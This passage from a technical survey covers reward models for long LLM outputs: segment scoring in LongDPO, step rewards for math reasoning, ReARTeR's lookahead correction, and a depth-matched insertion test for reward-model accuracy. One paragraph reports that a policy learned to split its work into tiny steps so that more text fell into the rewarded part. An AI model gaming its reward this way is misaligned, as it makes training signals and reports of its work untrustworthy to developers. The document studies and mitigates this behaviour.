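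The weight η worked best at 0.8 to 1. Training took about 5% more time per batch and 3% more memory, but running the finished classifier takes no extra time or memory. Average accuracy over the six parts of two general benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. With GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained with the new classifier beat those trained with an ordinary one in 61% to 66% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

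These gains may not carry over to long responses. The teacher learned to compare texts by training on a dataset of single sentences, and the classifier trained on conversations. Longer responses would also require much more computation, because the teacher's attention pattern has an entry for every pair of tokens. Comparing two 300-token sequences takes 600² = 360,000 entries, while comparing two 8,000-token sequences takes 256 million.

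### Scoring segments and steps

Rewarding each segment separately narrows down which passage was good or bad. LongDPO applies this to long writing. The policy writes a text in up to four segments of at most 2,048 tokens each, generating four candidates for every segment. Llama-3.1-70B rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles, given the instruction and the segments already chosen.

The method then selects a highly rated candidate as the chosen segment and randomly selects another as the rejected one. If the chosen segment's average rating is 2.5 or less, the policy rewrites it using the judge's criticism. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to prefer the chosen segment, given the text before it.

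Ping and colleagues compared the result with ordinary DPO on complete responses. The table shows GPT-4o's quality scores for two policies.

| Requested length in words | Llama, DPO | Llama, LongDPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, LongDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 500 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 91.9 |
| 500–2,000 | 85.5 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| 4,000–20,000 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 85.4 |

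The two policies gained 4 and 7 points on the longest texts, but the gains did not grow steadily with length. The two methods also used different training data, since LongDPO added the rewriting and a consistency check. When Ping and colleagues trained both ways on the same data, segment-level training improved scores on another long-writing benchmark by only 1 to 2 points. Much of LongDPO's advantage may therefore come from better training examples.

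Segment scoring could help a classifier that is better at detecting errors near the end of its input, because each segment would be at the end when the classifier scored it. This would be true even of a report's first paragraph. But the input would still get longer with every segment. LongDPO's results don't test this idea, because it used a generative judge, not a classifier.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply a finer-grained reward to mathematics. They examined 3,000 incorrect solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came after 34% of the steps. Standard GRPO penalizes these correct steps as much as the mistake that follows.

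Their method uses a process reward model only to find the first error. The steps before the error get a partial reward of 0.5, and the step with the error and all later steps get 0. Suppose one of two solutions is correct, and the other has ten equally long steps with its first error at step 5. The correct solution has an average reward of 1 and the wrong one has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the group mean is 0.6. Subtracting the mean gives steps 1 to 4 of the wrong solution an advantage of −0.1 and steps 5 to 10 an advantage of −0.6. For more capable starting models, the method also raises negative advantages for the correct steps to zero.

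Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with standard GRPO, and each training step took about 10% longer. A rival method that averaged the step scores into one number for the whole solution did worse than standard GRPO on all three policies. Detailed scores may therefore lose their benefit if the training algorithm spreads them evenly over the response.

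Step rewards also create new problems. The policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps because this moved more text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced the splitting by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. The process reward model may also flag an error too late, which was common among Yeadon and colleagues' judges. If it flags step 7 instead of step 5 in the example, step 5 counts as correct and its advantage rises from −0.6 to −0.15.

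### What segment scoring misses

Some errors don't belong to any one segment. If a hotel has 40 rooms in chapter 1 and 60 in chapter 9, each chapter can be fine on its own. If a judge scores each of eight equal segments without seeing the others, two statements at random positions in the response have only a one in eight chance of being in the same segment, so the judge would miss about seven in eight contradictions between such statements. It would also miss omissions, poor overall structure and repetition across segments.

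LongDPO reduces this problem by storing facts from earlier segments. A program splits each new candidate into 128-word blocks and compares each block with every stored fact, using vectors that represent their meaning. The judge then checks the blocks that are similar enough to a fact, and the method skips any candidate that contradicts a stored fact.

On fact-checking tasks, the policy averaged 72.9% before training. After training, it averaged 73.7% with the memory and 72.3% without it. The gain is small, and these tasks don't directly measure contradictions within the policy's own long texts. The memory also checks new text against old text, so if chapter 1 gives the wrong number of rooms, chapter 9 gets rejected for giving the right one.

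Combining segment scores with a score for the whole response would cover both errors within a segment and problems across the response, such as contradictions, omissions and poor structure. The whole-response score would still be unevenly accurate, but that would matter mainly for the problems across the response.

### Looking ahead and looking for evidence

ReARTeR corrects early scores by letting the policy continue. After scoring step *t*, the system simulates the next step, scores that too, and moves the first score part of the way towards the second:

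new r_t = r_t + α × (r_(t+1) − r_t)

If an early step scores 0.40, the simulated next step scores 0.70, and α is 0.5, the early step's new score is 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.55. ReARTeR rewrites steps that score 0.5 or less, so the correction would prevent this step from being rewritten. The simulation stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, or after three steps.

Removing the correction lowered the share of responses containing the right answer by 0.6 to 3.0 points across four question sets and two language models. Most of the sets had 500 questions, so each drop could be due to chance, but all eight went in the same direction. Looking ahead also takes time. With three candidates per step and up to three simulated steps per candidate, one decision could require nine extra steps, each of which may include a document search.

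The correction helps only if the later score is more reliable. If a step makes a false assumption that goes unnoticed, the next step can look sound, and the correction would then raise the faulty step's score. The correction is also less useful for prose, where the next paragraph often doesn't depend on the fact that was wrong.

A judge that searches for evidence could avoid the position problem for factual claims. It would list the claims in a response, look up each one separately, and combine the results into a score. Each check would have its own short input, so the claim's position in the response wouldn't matter. But the judge would still have to read the whole response to list the claims, and it could overlook those in the middle. An 8,000-token response with 400 sentences might need 400 searches, or 12,800 for a batch of 32 such responses. Searching also can't determine whether a story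 contradicts itself.

### Testing a reward model before training

A developer can check for uneven accuracy before training starts by running a matched insertion test on the policy's own writing:

1. Sample about 200 responses from the policy at each length it will produce in training, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 14,000 tokens.
2. Write flawed passages based on mistakes the policy really makes, and a sound version of each.
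3. Insert each pair of passages at five depths in the same response, including the very beginning and end.
4. Score all the copies in the same way as in training. If a judge will compare responses directly, show it every pair in both orders.
5. Calculate 2a − 1 at each depth, counting ties as half.

With 200 responses per depth, the developer would detect a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy about four times in five. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% equally often would take about 900 responses per depth. Reusing the same responses at every depth and comparing the results response by response can reduce the number needed. Testing 200 responses at five depths and three lengths requires 6,000 classifier scores.

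A classifier can detect early and late errors equally accurately but still penalize them unequally in training. Suppose it always lowers the score by 0.08 for an early error and by 0.32 for a late one. It ranks every matched pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100% for both. But if the scores of ordinary responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8, GRPO lowers the advantage by about 0.1 for the early error and 0.4 for the late one. The developer should therefore also record the average drop in score, divided by the standard deviation of scores for that prompt.

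The test should cover padding and contradictions as well as false statements. Inserting near-duplicate paragraphs, like those in LongWriter-Zero's outputs, would show whether the reward model detects padding equally well throughout a response. To test contradictions, the developer could keep one statement fixed and move the conflicting one further away. Repeating the test during training would also be useful, because the policy's responses may become longer and its mistakes may change.
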